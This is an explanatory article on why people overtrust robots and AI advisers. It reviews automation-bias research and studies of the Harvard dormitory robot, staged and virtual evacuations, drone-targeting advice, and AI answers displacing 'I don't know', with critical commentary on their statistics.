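# Overtrust in robots and virtual agents: why people rely on them too much, and how it is measured and reduced

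## What overtrust in a robot or virtual agent means

Overtrust in a robot or virtual agent is trust that exceeds what the agent can do, or intends to do, in the situation at hand. A visitor who follows a guide robot past a clearly marked exit may be overtrusting it, as may a patient who accepts a chatbot's advice on a dose without reading the leaflet. Someone can overtrust an agent by underestimating how likely it is to fail or how serious a failure would be. The subject grew out of older research on autopilots, alarms and other automation, and takes most of its vocabulary from that research.

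### Trust and reliance

Many researchers start from the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on how people use automated systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the agent's advice or leaving a task to it, whatever the person's attitude.

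Trust and reliance usually go together, since people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. But people can also rely on a robot without trusting it. A traveller with four minutes to catch a train might distrust a station's information robot because it has been wrong before, but still follow its directions because the departure board is at the far end of the hall. Institutions can have a similar effect. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom preferred to use risk-assessment software they did not regard as particularly reliable, because it reduced the professional risk attached to their decisions. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find the effort too great.

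Over-reliance means following an agent when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. Experimenters can observe all three in people's behaviour, but overtrust is harder to observe because it concerns an attitude. It is a failure of trust calibration, the match between a user's trust and the agent's reliability. Researchers usually infer overtrust from over-reliance, though this inference can fail, as the example of the traveller on the wrong platform shows.

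### The origins in research on automation

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left in charge.

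According to Lee and See, trusting a system beyond its capability leads to misuse, while trusting it too little leads to disuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

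They asked for more than a match between the overall levels of trust and capability. A large difference in capability should also produce a large difference in trust, which they called resolution. Trust should be specific to both the function and the moment. A hospital delivery robot may navigate corridors almost perfectly but have no medical knowledge. If a patient has high trust in everything the robot does, and therefore believes its answer to a question about tablets, that trust lacks functional specificity. Much overtrust in agents plausibly arises this way, when people extend trust that is justified for one function to another.

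Overtrust is related to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contrary information from other sources. This bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss something because the system failed to report it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 cockpit simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

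In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in 80 undergraduates on a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

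Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The students over-relied on the aid even though, on average, they underestimated its reliability. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Commission errors did correlate with the feeling that the aid let students off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). A general opinion about a machine's reliability may not determine what people do when an instruction appears and the joystick needs attention.

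### How agents differ from alarms

An embodied agent has a body that users can see, either a physical robot or an animated figure. A virtual agent appears on a screen or in virtual reality and has no physical body. People communicate with a conversational agent through text or speech, whether or not it has a visible body. These categories overlap. For example, an animated museum guide that answers spoken questions belongs to all three.

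A cockpit alarm is much easier to judge than a conversational agent. It has one meaning and two states, and a pilot who has heard it many times can form some idea of how often it is false. A conversational agent answers questions nobody has asked it before, so its user often has no record of how well it answers them. Its answers can also sound sure or hesitant whether or not they are correct. (How well an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy is called confidence calibration, which is separate from the user's trust.) Wording affected how people responded to software long before modern chatbots. Lee and See mention research in which dominant users liked a computer that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

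Robots can also appear to have intentions of their own, whereas an alarm plainly serves only the purpose its designers gave it. Lee and See observed that automation has no intentions of its own, but that people may attribute intentions and motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech. When a robot approaches and makes a request, people may wonder what it wants or who sent it. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Trust as Extended Control* that users cannot see a robot's internal workings and have to infer them from its behaviour, and that this opacity can make people suspicious of its goals. Presumably, it can also lead them to think better of those goals than the facts justify.

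### Competence and intentions

A person can be wrong about an agent's competence, or about its intentions and those of whoever controls it. Research on trust between people has long separated ability from benevolence, the extent to which the other party's motives match one's own. Someone who trusts a navigation robot with a faulty map is wrong about its competence. A robot that a thief steers through an office may be extremely competent, but someone who trusts it is wrong about the thief's intentions.

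Some evidence suggests that users distinguish between trusting a robot's morals and trusting its performance. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a word-guessing game as the teammate of a small humanoid robot, with a chocolate at stake. Partway through, the robot became mean or began to play against its partner. Ratings of the robot's moral trustworthiness dropped significantly from their initial level, while ratings of its performance did not (p = 0.07). This evidence is weak because technical problems left only 14 people in the analysis, and a p-value of 0.07 hardly rules out a real drop in performance ratings.

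The best-known study of misplaced trust in a robot's intentions took place at two Harvard dormitories in 2016. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a small wheeled robot stood beside a door that opened only with a resident's card and asked people who approached to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which carried a camera and could not show that it was allowed inside. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers follow, and less than a week before the study, students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents.

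In one variation, the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In another, it carried a box of cookies, displayed the branding of "Robot Grub", a delivery company the researchers had made up, and said it was making a delivery. The study included 72 trials with 108 people.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
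| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Cookie-delivery robot, asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Groups let the plain robot in far more often than individuals did, and individuals let it in far more often when it was disguised. The difference between entering and leaving was not statistically significant. Booth and colleagues concluded from this that individuals were as likely to help in either direction, but 10 trials in one direction and 16 in the other are too few to establish this.

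Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, which they defined as a belief that the robot will not deceive the person or put them at risk. The count therefore assumes that everyone who opened the door held that belief, but some clearly had other reasons. One woman said she let the robot in solely to share the video on Snapchat. The researchers also suggest that people may find it rude to shut a door on a robot that asks nicely. They did not test a human stranger making the same request, but people let other people through doors too. The researchers cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

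In 15 trials, somebody mentioned during the encounter or in the interview afterwards that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those the participants helped it. Booth and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. A person who suspects a bomb and still opens the door is a poor example of someone who believes the robot is harmless, though some participants may have thought of a bomb only when the interviewer asked about concerns.

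Two findings suggest that trust played a part. People who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38), although they gave that rating after the encounter and some may have adjusted it to match what they had just done. The cookie disguise is better evidence, because it gave people a reason to think they knew the robot's purpose without changing its competence or manners. Participants who met the plain robot often said they could not tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the disguised one believed it was delivering cookies. With the disguise, the share of individuals who let the robot in rose from 19% to 76%. Politeness alone does not easily explain that rise, unless people also feel more obliged to help a robot with a job to do. The disguise was a box and a logo, which anyone with bad intentions could have copied. Overtrust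 is therefore a fair description of at least part of what happened when individuals met the delivery robot. The evidence for overtrust is much weaker for groups, who let the robot in at similar rates with or without the cookies.

The dispute is partly about how to define overtrust. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues found in *Overtrusting robots* that research on it lacked clear concepts and a shared framework.

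### Bad outcomes and reasonable reliance

The students who let the robot into the dormitories may have misjudged it even though nothing bad happened. A person can also follow an agent into a serious mistake without having trusted it too much. In Skitka's flying task, the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, while students who worked without it averaged about 84 correct responses. A student who obeyed the aid blindly would therefore have made 12 errors but still beaten the average unaided student. All 12 errors would count as over-reliance, but they would reflect poor judgement only because the student could have checked the gauges. Without the gauges, obeying the aid might have been the best policy available, even with the same 12 errors.

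Jovchevski and colleagues define automation bias so that it applies only when evidence against the system's output is available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if there is no contrary evidence. Someone with the expertise the role requires must also be able to recognise the conflict without unreasonable effort. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at the evidence and strong when the person considers it and follows the system anyway.

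Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the system's, which made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues classify the 38 as strong automation bias. An obvious objection is that deferring to a good system is rational when one is unsure of oneself. They answer it with an imagined loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income. The officer knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such people, but defers to its "high risk" label anyway because the software has usually been right.

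The officer does seem to be at fault, because the officer knew of a specific weakness that applied to this applicant. The reply is less convincing for a pathologist who has no particular reason to doubt the software on the sample at hand. If that pathologist switches to a wrong answer, the error alone does not show that they trusted the software too much. That depends on how often the software is right on samples of that kind, and on what the pathologist could have known about its weaknesses before switching.

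## Evacuation experiments: people who follow a robot into danger

In evacuation experiments, researchers try to give participants clear evidence against trusting a robot. They stage an emergency in which the robot directs people away from an exit they have just used or can see, then count how many follow it. Papers on emergency robots often cite the results as evidence that people overtrust such robots, but following the robot was clearly a mistake in only some of the experiments.

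### The mock fire at Georgia Tech

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, used a guide robot in a staged fire. They paid each volunteer $10 and did not mention an emergency. Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher steered it. The robot took an efficient route for half of the 26 participants in the main experiment. For the other half, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room.

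Behind the closed door, participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers released artificial smoke that filled the hallway through which participants had entered the building and set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and white arms for pointing. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

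The participants probably understood what the robot meant. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, lecture slides on this research, that the team had already tested guide robot designs on 368 people. In those tests, people could not tell where to go from a robot's movement alone, but they found its directions easy to follow when it had several arms.

All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Robinette, then a doctoral student, had expected people to trust the robot too little and thought the team would have to prove it was trustworthy, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

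The figure of 26 does not include every participant. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reported that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that two others stayed in the conference room. If the two who stayed are counted as not following the robot, 26 of 28 people followed it, or 93%.

A result of 26 out of 26 is also weak evidence about the effect of the robot's earlier errors, which could have lowered people's trust considerably and still left enough for everyone to follow. Even the effect on behaviour is uncertain with so few people, since 13 out of 13 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as about 75%.

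Following the robot may not have been a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway that led back to the entrance, and the robot pointed to a back exit. Someone who knew nothing about the fire might sensibly have chosen that exit even without a robot. The main experiment is therefore strong evidence that people relied on the robot, but weaker evidence that they relied on it too much.

### Errors before and during the emergency

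Robinette and colleagues also ran three very small follow-up conditions in which the robot's failures were harder to excuse. Wagner's slides list five people who met an immobilised robot and six who received incorrect guidance. The press release gives a total of 42 volunteers, which leaves five for the remaining condition, the "broken robot". In several of these trials, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. Most people still followed it when the alarm sounded.

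The robot pointed the six people who received incorrect guidance to a dark room with no discernible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Robinette and colleagues report that the majority, meaning at least four, did not leave safely the way they had come in. Some of them did what the robot indicated, but anyone who stood in the hallway, unsure what to do, would also be counted. The sample is too small to support a percentage, since with a result of four out of six the true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

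The timing of the robot's errors seems to have mattered. According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. This is somewhat reasonable, because a wrong turn on the way to a meeting is poor evidence about whether a robot knows the fire exits. When the robot lit up and pointed after the alarm went off, it may have seemed to be doing the job printed on its side, until it visibly failed at that job by pointing to a dark, blocked room.

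A robot's earlier mistakes reduced trust more in on-screen experiments than in the mock fire. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) simulated an evacuation with a virtual maze in which people chose whether to use a robot for guidance. In a similar navigation task, Robinette found a significant loss of trust after a single failure. Georgia Tech attributes the contrast to the pressure of a realistic emergency. That may be right, but the mock fire also differed in having a physical robot, a real building and researchers close by.

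In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) later repeated the surprise emergency with many more people. They set off a smoke alarm while unsuspecting volunteers were taking part in a study with a robot, which then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. (That percentage fits 101 of 106 people, so the calculation probably leaves out six.) The longer walk may have delayed the followers somewhat, but it still led to an exit, so this result too is mainly evidence of reliance rather than overtrust.

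### Emergencies in virtual reality

Staged fires are hard to repeat and to make frightening. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that people could get hurt if a staged emergency is convincing enough to make them panic, and that the data are of doubtful value if it is unconvincing. They therefore built a virtual reality testbed where they could simulate a fire or a shooting and record how participants moved, where they looked and how tightly they gripped the controls.

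*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the testbed. A physical robot greets the participant and explains the study's supposed purpose, which is to collect feedback on possible new campus buildings with robots as guides. The robot also says that a separate program chooses the buildings and events at random. During the consent procedure, participants learn that these events could include life-threatening emergencies. The participant then sits in a swivel chair and puts on a headset and shoe attachments that turn sliding feet into virtual steps. The headset shows a copy of the laboratory, with the robot standing in the same place as in the real room.

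A virtual lift takes the pair to the first building, where the robot gives a tour of a few minutes. It then tells the participant that they can go anywhere and use any object, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It also explains that any visible exit will lead back to the lift. At the end of the visit, it asks the participant to pick an exit and lead the way out. Holbrook and colleagues included these steps so that nobody would later follow the robot merely because they thought the simulation required it.

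In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before finding the right room, where the participant uses a virtual tablet to rate how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems. A few seconds later, the participant hears gunshots and screams. A computer-controlled character dies in view of the participant, a large window shatters, and other characters flee through nearby exits. The participant can also hide behind a whiteboard in the room.

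In the shooting scenario, the robot asks the participant to follow it, repeatedly recommends hiding when escape is possible, and finally tries to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman. For a comparison group, the robot announces, "There is an emergency, I will power down", and then becomes inert. In the fire scenario of Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, smoke fills the building and bystanders collapse while the robot leads the participant away from clearly marked exits.

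### The UC Merced study of 2026

In late 2026, a team led by the University of California, Merced, published an experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior* that closely resembles this design. Hong (2026) reports the main results in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article on the South Korean news site Insight. About 300 university students took part in scenarios with a fire or a gunman. The virtual laboratory matched the real one down to a red stapler on a desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the participant's neck released the smell of smoke and a heater supplied warm air. For the shooting scenario, the researchers recorded their own screams and the sound of breaking glass.

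Before the emergency, the robot went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes. It then announced the emergency and told the students to follow. According to Hong, 59% of them passed a safe exit or hiding place and went towards the flames or the gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) also reports nearly three in five. A humanoid robot led 69% of participants towards the danger, and a non-humanoid robot led 49%. When the robot switched itself off instead, every participant promptly fled to safety or hid. Students who liked the robot were more likely to follow it.

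The overall figure of 59% is halfway between 69% and 49%, so about the same number of people probably met each robot. If the 300 students were split evenly between the two robots and the switched-off condition, each group had about 100 people. The gap of 20 percentage points would then have a margin of error of about 13 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 points.

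| Experiment | Setting | Where the robot led people | Share who followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinette and colleagues, main experiment | Real building, artificial smoke | A back exit, away from the entrance | 26 of 26 |
| Nayyar, Paik and colleagues | Surprise smoke alarm | A distant, less familiar exit | 95% |
| UC Merced, humanoid robot | Virtual fire or shooting | Towards the danger | 69% |
| UC Merced, non-humanoid robot | Virtual fire or shooting | Towards the danger | 49% |

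The virtual experiment produced the lowest rates of following but the best evidence of over-reliance, because its participants could see or hear that the robot was leading them the wrong way. The lower rates don't show that virtual reality makes people more cautious, since far fewer people might have followed the Georgia Tech robot if it had led them towards flames. They also don't show that the admitted errors made people more careful, because that would require a comparison with a robot that had made no errors.

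### What the switched-off robot rules out

In the switched-off condition, everyone fled to safety or hid. It is therefore very unlikely that people went the wrong way just because they missed the exits, froze, or lost their bearings in an unfamiliar virtual building. Stress alone also cannot have narrowed their attention so much that they could no longer find a way to protect themselves.

Stress could still narrow people's attention onto a robot that moves and talks. This is part of the UC Merced researchers' explanation, which Hong summarises as extreme stress narrowing what people see and consider and strengthening their urge to lean on others. The mock fire offers some support, since Wagner reports that few participants noticed the exit sign and that they focused on the robot. But they had come in through that exit earlier in the session, and missing the sign would not by itself make them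 forget the door. Wagner also notes that evacuees tend to leave the way they came in.

Eye-tracking could show how much attention affects whether people follow a robot. Holbrook and colleagues planned to examine whether stress keeps people from noticing exit signs, and whether the time they spend looking at the signs or the robot predicts what they do. Narrowed attention would explain much more if the students who followed the robot never looked at an exit than if they looked at one and walked past.

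Disbelief in the danger is harder to rule out as an explanation. Participants in the mock fire rated its realism low, although their scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably. Someone who suspects a drill loses nothing by following the robot to see what happens next. Participants in virtual reality also know that the gunman cannot shoot them.

Hong takes the switched-off result as a sign that the students did not treat the emergency as a joke. It does show that they knew what to do in a fire or a shooting and were willing to do it. But people playing along with a simulation might also run from the fire when left alone and follow a guide when there was one. The result is therefore good evidence that the students took the task seriously, but much weaker evidence that they felt in danger.

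Holbrook and colleagues say that participants in earlier versions took the simulated shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments. That is only partly reassuring, because one of those physical experiments was the mock fire that participants had found unrealistic. People may also regard virtual robots differently from physical ones. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants treated a virtual robot as a collaborator, while those with a physical robot played down its autonomy. The 2023 experiment with a surprise smoke alarm is probably the best check on disbelief, since the volunteers had no warning and nearly all of them followed the robot, though they did not have to walk towards a visible fire.

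When the robot is switched off, the participant simultaneously loses a possible source of information, an authority, a companion and the voice that has been giving the experiment's instructions. Any of these losses could account for the difference between 59% and 0%.

### Knowledge and authority

At the time of the mock fire, Wagner explained that people think robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. The claim that people think robots never make mistakes fits the evidence badly, because thirteen participants at Georgia Tech followed the robot just after seeing it make mistakes, and the robot at UC Merced admitted its own. Wagner may still be right that people overestimate what robots know. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might have a direct link to the building's fire alarms, and a participant can't quickly find out whether it does.

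In a simulation, a participant might reasonably suppose that the robot knows where the gunman is, because both are software. The testbed's designers seem to have anticipated this, since their robot says that its software is separate from the program that controls events. Some participants may not have believed or remembered this once the shooting started.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to the reasons a robot gives. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) tested a robot whose directions differed from the movement of a simulated crowd. People were more inclined to follow the robot when it explained itself. This is consistent with them treating it as a source of information, though an explanation might also make a robot seem more considerate.

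The difference between the two UC Merced robots is hard for this account to explain, because a human-like body gives no information about where the fire is. People may, however, infer from such a body that the robot is intelligent. If belief in the robot's knowledge drives following, the testbed's ratings of intelligence should predict who follows at least as well as its ratings of likability. Hong mentions a link between following and liking, but none between following and intelligence.

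Georgia Tech's researchers also suspected that the robot, which had an official title on its side, had become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. In *How I AI*, UC Merced's profile of the laboratory, Holbrook describes a similar interest in cases where people no longer feel personally responsible because the robot is "in charge". In one of the laboratory's studies, more than half of the participants delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay. Skitka's flying task gives some indirect support to the idea that people give up responsibility to the robot, since it linked off-loaded responsibility to commission errors.

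People may follow a robot because they think it knows the way, or because they think it has the authority to decide, as they might with a fire warden. These reasons are easy to confuse because knowledge and authority usually go together. Only the first is clearly overtrust, since someone who doubts the robot may still feel obliged to obey it. The participants at Georgia Tech said they trusted the robot, but they said so after following it and may have been justifying what they had done.

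A simple way to test whether official status explains why people follow the robot would be to repeat the mock fire with the same robot and directions, but with "Floor Cleaner" written on its side. If people followed it as readily as they followed the emergency guide, official status could not explain much. If they mostly ignored it, researchers would still have to find out whether people thought a cleaning robot lacked the authority to direct them or lacked information about the exits.

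### Company

The UC Merced researchers emphasize the wish for company. They suggest that people under extreme stress look for others to depend on, an instinct that becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. This fits their findings that students who liked the robot followed it more often and that the robot that looked more like a person had more followers. If the 2026 study kept the testbed's order of events, the students rated the robot shortly before the emergency, so they could not have adjusted those ratings to justify following it.

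However, liking the robot may reflect a good opinion of robots in general, which would probably lead a person to find this one both likable and competent. Also, in the testbed's shooting scenario, other human-looking characters flee through the nearby exits, so a student who mainly wanted company could have run with them. One could reply that the student had just toured two buildings with the robot, while the other characters were strangers. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation depend on familiarity as well as company.

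In the surprise smoke alarm experiment, some participants were in groups and so already had human company, but only about 5% of all participants refused to follow the robot. Unless very few participants were in groups, most of those who were must have followed it too. A desire for company might still make people more likely to follow a robot, but they evidently follow robots without it.

### Obeying the experimenter

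At the beginning of the session, the Georgia Tech researchers had asked the volunteers to follow the robot. A student who came out of the conference room and saw the same robot pointing somewhere could reasonably have thought that the request still applied. A student who followed it for that reason would have been obeying the researchers, whose instructions the robot seemed to relay.

Most people followed the robot even after an experimenter said that it had broken down, which is evidence against the idea that they followed it only because the experimenter had asked them to. But the groups were very small, and the robot was lit up and giving directions when the participants next saw it, so they may have thought someone had repaired it.

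The virtual testbed deals with the problem more thoroughly. Participants practise leaving the robot's side, learn that every exit works, and choose one for themselves, so they have little reason to think that the software will stop them from leaving. They may still think that the researchers would prefer them to stay with the guide. The robot explains the task, directs the tour, tells participants when to explore, and asks them to lead the way out. Participants who follow these instructions throughout the session get a lot of practice in obeying the robot.

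The switched-off condition cannot show whether people followed the robot out of obedience to the researchers, because a robot that powers down leaves no instruction to obey. The comparison between the two robots is more informative. If both gave the same instructions on behalf of the same researchers, obedience would not explain why 69% followed one and 49% followed the other, so some response to the robot itself must account for the difference.

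Obedience could still explain much of the 49%. Researchers could test this by having a loudspeaker on the wall make and admit the same two mistakes, then give the same order to go towards the fire. If about half of the participants obeyed the loudspeaker too, the non-humanoid robot would have added little to the effect of a voice giving orders in an experiment.

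## How confident advice displaces a person's own judgement

In experiments on advice, participants first give their own answer, with more or less doubt. They then receive the agent's advice, compare it with their answer and make a final choice. Researchers can see what the advice changed because they have both answers. Evacuation experiments don't record what participants would have done just before the robot gave its order.

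When a question has only two possible answers, and the person and the agent make mistakes independently, a person who disagrees with the agent should switch if the agent is more likely to be right. Someone who is 70% sure should switch if the agent is right 90% of the time, but not if it is right 60% of the time. People who overtrust the agent overestimate its accuracy, so they may switch when they shouldn't. People can also make this mistake by underestimating their own accuracy, and their final choice alone isn't enough to tell which happened. If the advice is already on the screen when people read the question, they may never form a judgement of their own to compare it with.

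### Random advice in a drone simulation

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 undergraduates to act as operators of an armed drone. On each of 12 flights, the students saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a checkmark, meaning enemies, and four carried a tilde, meaning civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the student answered and rated their confidence again. The robot commented on this second answer, and the student then decided whether to fire a missile.

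To make students take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told students that enemies who were spared would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The robot said it was programmed for this kind of imagery but could make mistakes, and it left the decisions to the student. In fact, it could not process the images. It disagreed with the student on half of the flights, whether or not the student was right, and students were not told during the task which answers were correct.

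A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults and three virtual robots, which differed in how human they looked and behaved.

| Measure | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
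| Missile decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People almost never changed an answer that the robot agreed with, so merely having a second chance to answer does not explain the reversals. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so a fellow student who disagreed just as firmly might have changed as many minds. The kind of robot mattered little. A physical robot and a projected one had about the same influence in the first experiment, and reversal rates for the three virtual robots ranged only from 65.1% to 68.9%.

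### Doubt and the robot's apparent intelligence

There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct one. In Experiment 1, 72.1% of students' first answers were correct, which means the robot was right on only about 28% of the flights where it disagreed, and a student who ignored it completely would have done best.

If the students had reversed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were correct, they would have kept 41.7% of their correct answers (30.1% of the total) and fixed 58.3% of their wrong ones (another 16.3%), ending with about 46% correct. They actually got 53.8%, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. The figures fit a reversal rate of about 53% for correct first answers and 72% for wrong ones, which means the students still gave up more than half of the answers they had got right.

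By the same calculation, 44.8% of answers in Experiment 2 would have been correct if people had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate. Holbrook and colleagues observed only 41.3%, which suggests that people gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. But their regression found the opposite, as it had in Experiment 1. The conflict may arise because the published averages don't all cover the same flights. Accuracy fell sharply in both experiments, but only the first gives a usable estimate of how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

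Doubt probably explains much of why students reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. In Experiment 1, their initial confidence averaged 48.9 for answers they later reversed and 66.0 for answers they kept. In Experiment 2, the averages were 50.0 and 67.0. People were also less confident when their first answer was wrong, so doubt led them to reverse some answers that needed changing. But doubt also makes people vulnerable to bad advice. Someone who remembers the right symbol but isn't sure of it has little basis for resisting a robot that disagrees.

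People who switched to the robot's answer weren't necessarily convinced by it. In Experiment 1, their confidence afterward was 48.4, almost exactly what it had been before. In Experiment 2, it rose by about four points. Confidence rose much more when the robot agreed with people, by about 16 points in both experiments, even though it agreed or disagreed at random. Counting reversals doesn't capture this effect because the person's answer stays the same. The effect could still matter in practice, since a more confident operator has less reason to ask for another look before firing.

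People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, and they gained more confidence when it agreed with them. In Experiment 2, participants also rated the robot's ability at the task and their own from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"), giving the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85. The more capable they thought the robot was relative to themselves, the more they deferred to it. Switching answers is consistent with believing the robot is better at the task, so the mistake is in that belief.

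Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not merely because they were deferring to an authority. The evacuation experiments had left that question open. The ratings are imperfect evidence, though, because participants gave them after the last flight and may have been justifying having changed their minds.

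The participants overtrusted the robot, but their mistake was not especially foolish, because it would have been hard for them to discover that the robot was faulty. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have inferred this from the frequent disagreements. But a robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student on only about eight of the 12 flights, and would have had about a one in six chance of agreeing on six or fewer. Six agreements were therefore weak evidence against the robot. The participants had also heard it say that it was made for such images, and in Experiment 1 the researchers had programmed it to agree with each student on a practice trial.

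In both experiments, people were less likely to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies", which would have meant killing, than from "enemies" to "civilians". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to do harm may be less persuasive than bad advice to refrain from it. The participants were not soldiers and the memory game does not resemble real targeting, so the percentages can't be applied to drone crews.

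### Advice in place of "I don't know"

The drone task required an answer on every flight. Outside the laboratory, people can often decline to answer, and sometimes they should because they don't know enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline when an AI answer is available. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle that a character drives. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the space blank. Some could see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model, and the researchers chose these questions because the model got them wrong almost every time.

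The share of "I don't know" responses fell most in the second experiment, from 44% without AI to 3% with it. In the first, it fell from 36% to 6%. The other three experiments also recorded how many answers were correct. The table gives their results for participants with no money at stake, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| Experiment | Advice | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
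|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3 | On request | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4 | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 92% |

Over these three experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, a drop of about two thirds. If people had used the advice only where they had no idea of the answer, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many correct ones. So they also used it on questions they could have answered correctly from knowledge, reasoning or a guess, as well as on those where they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

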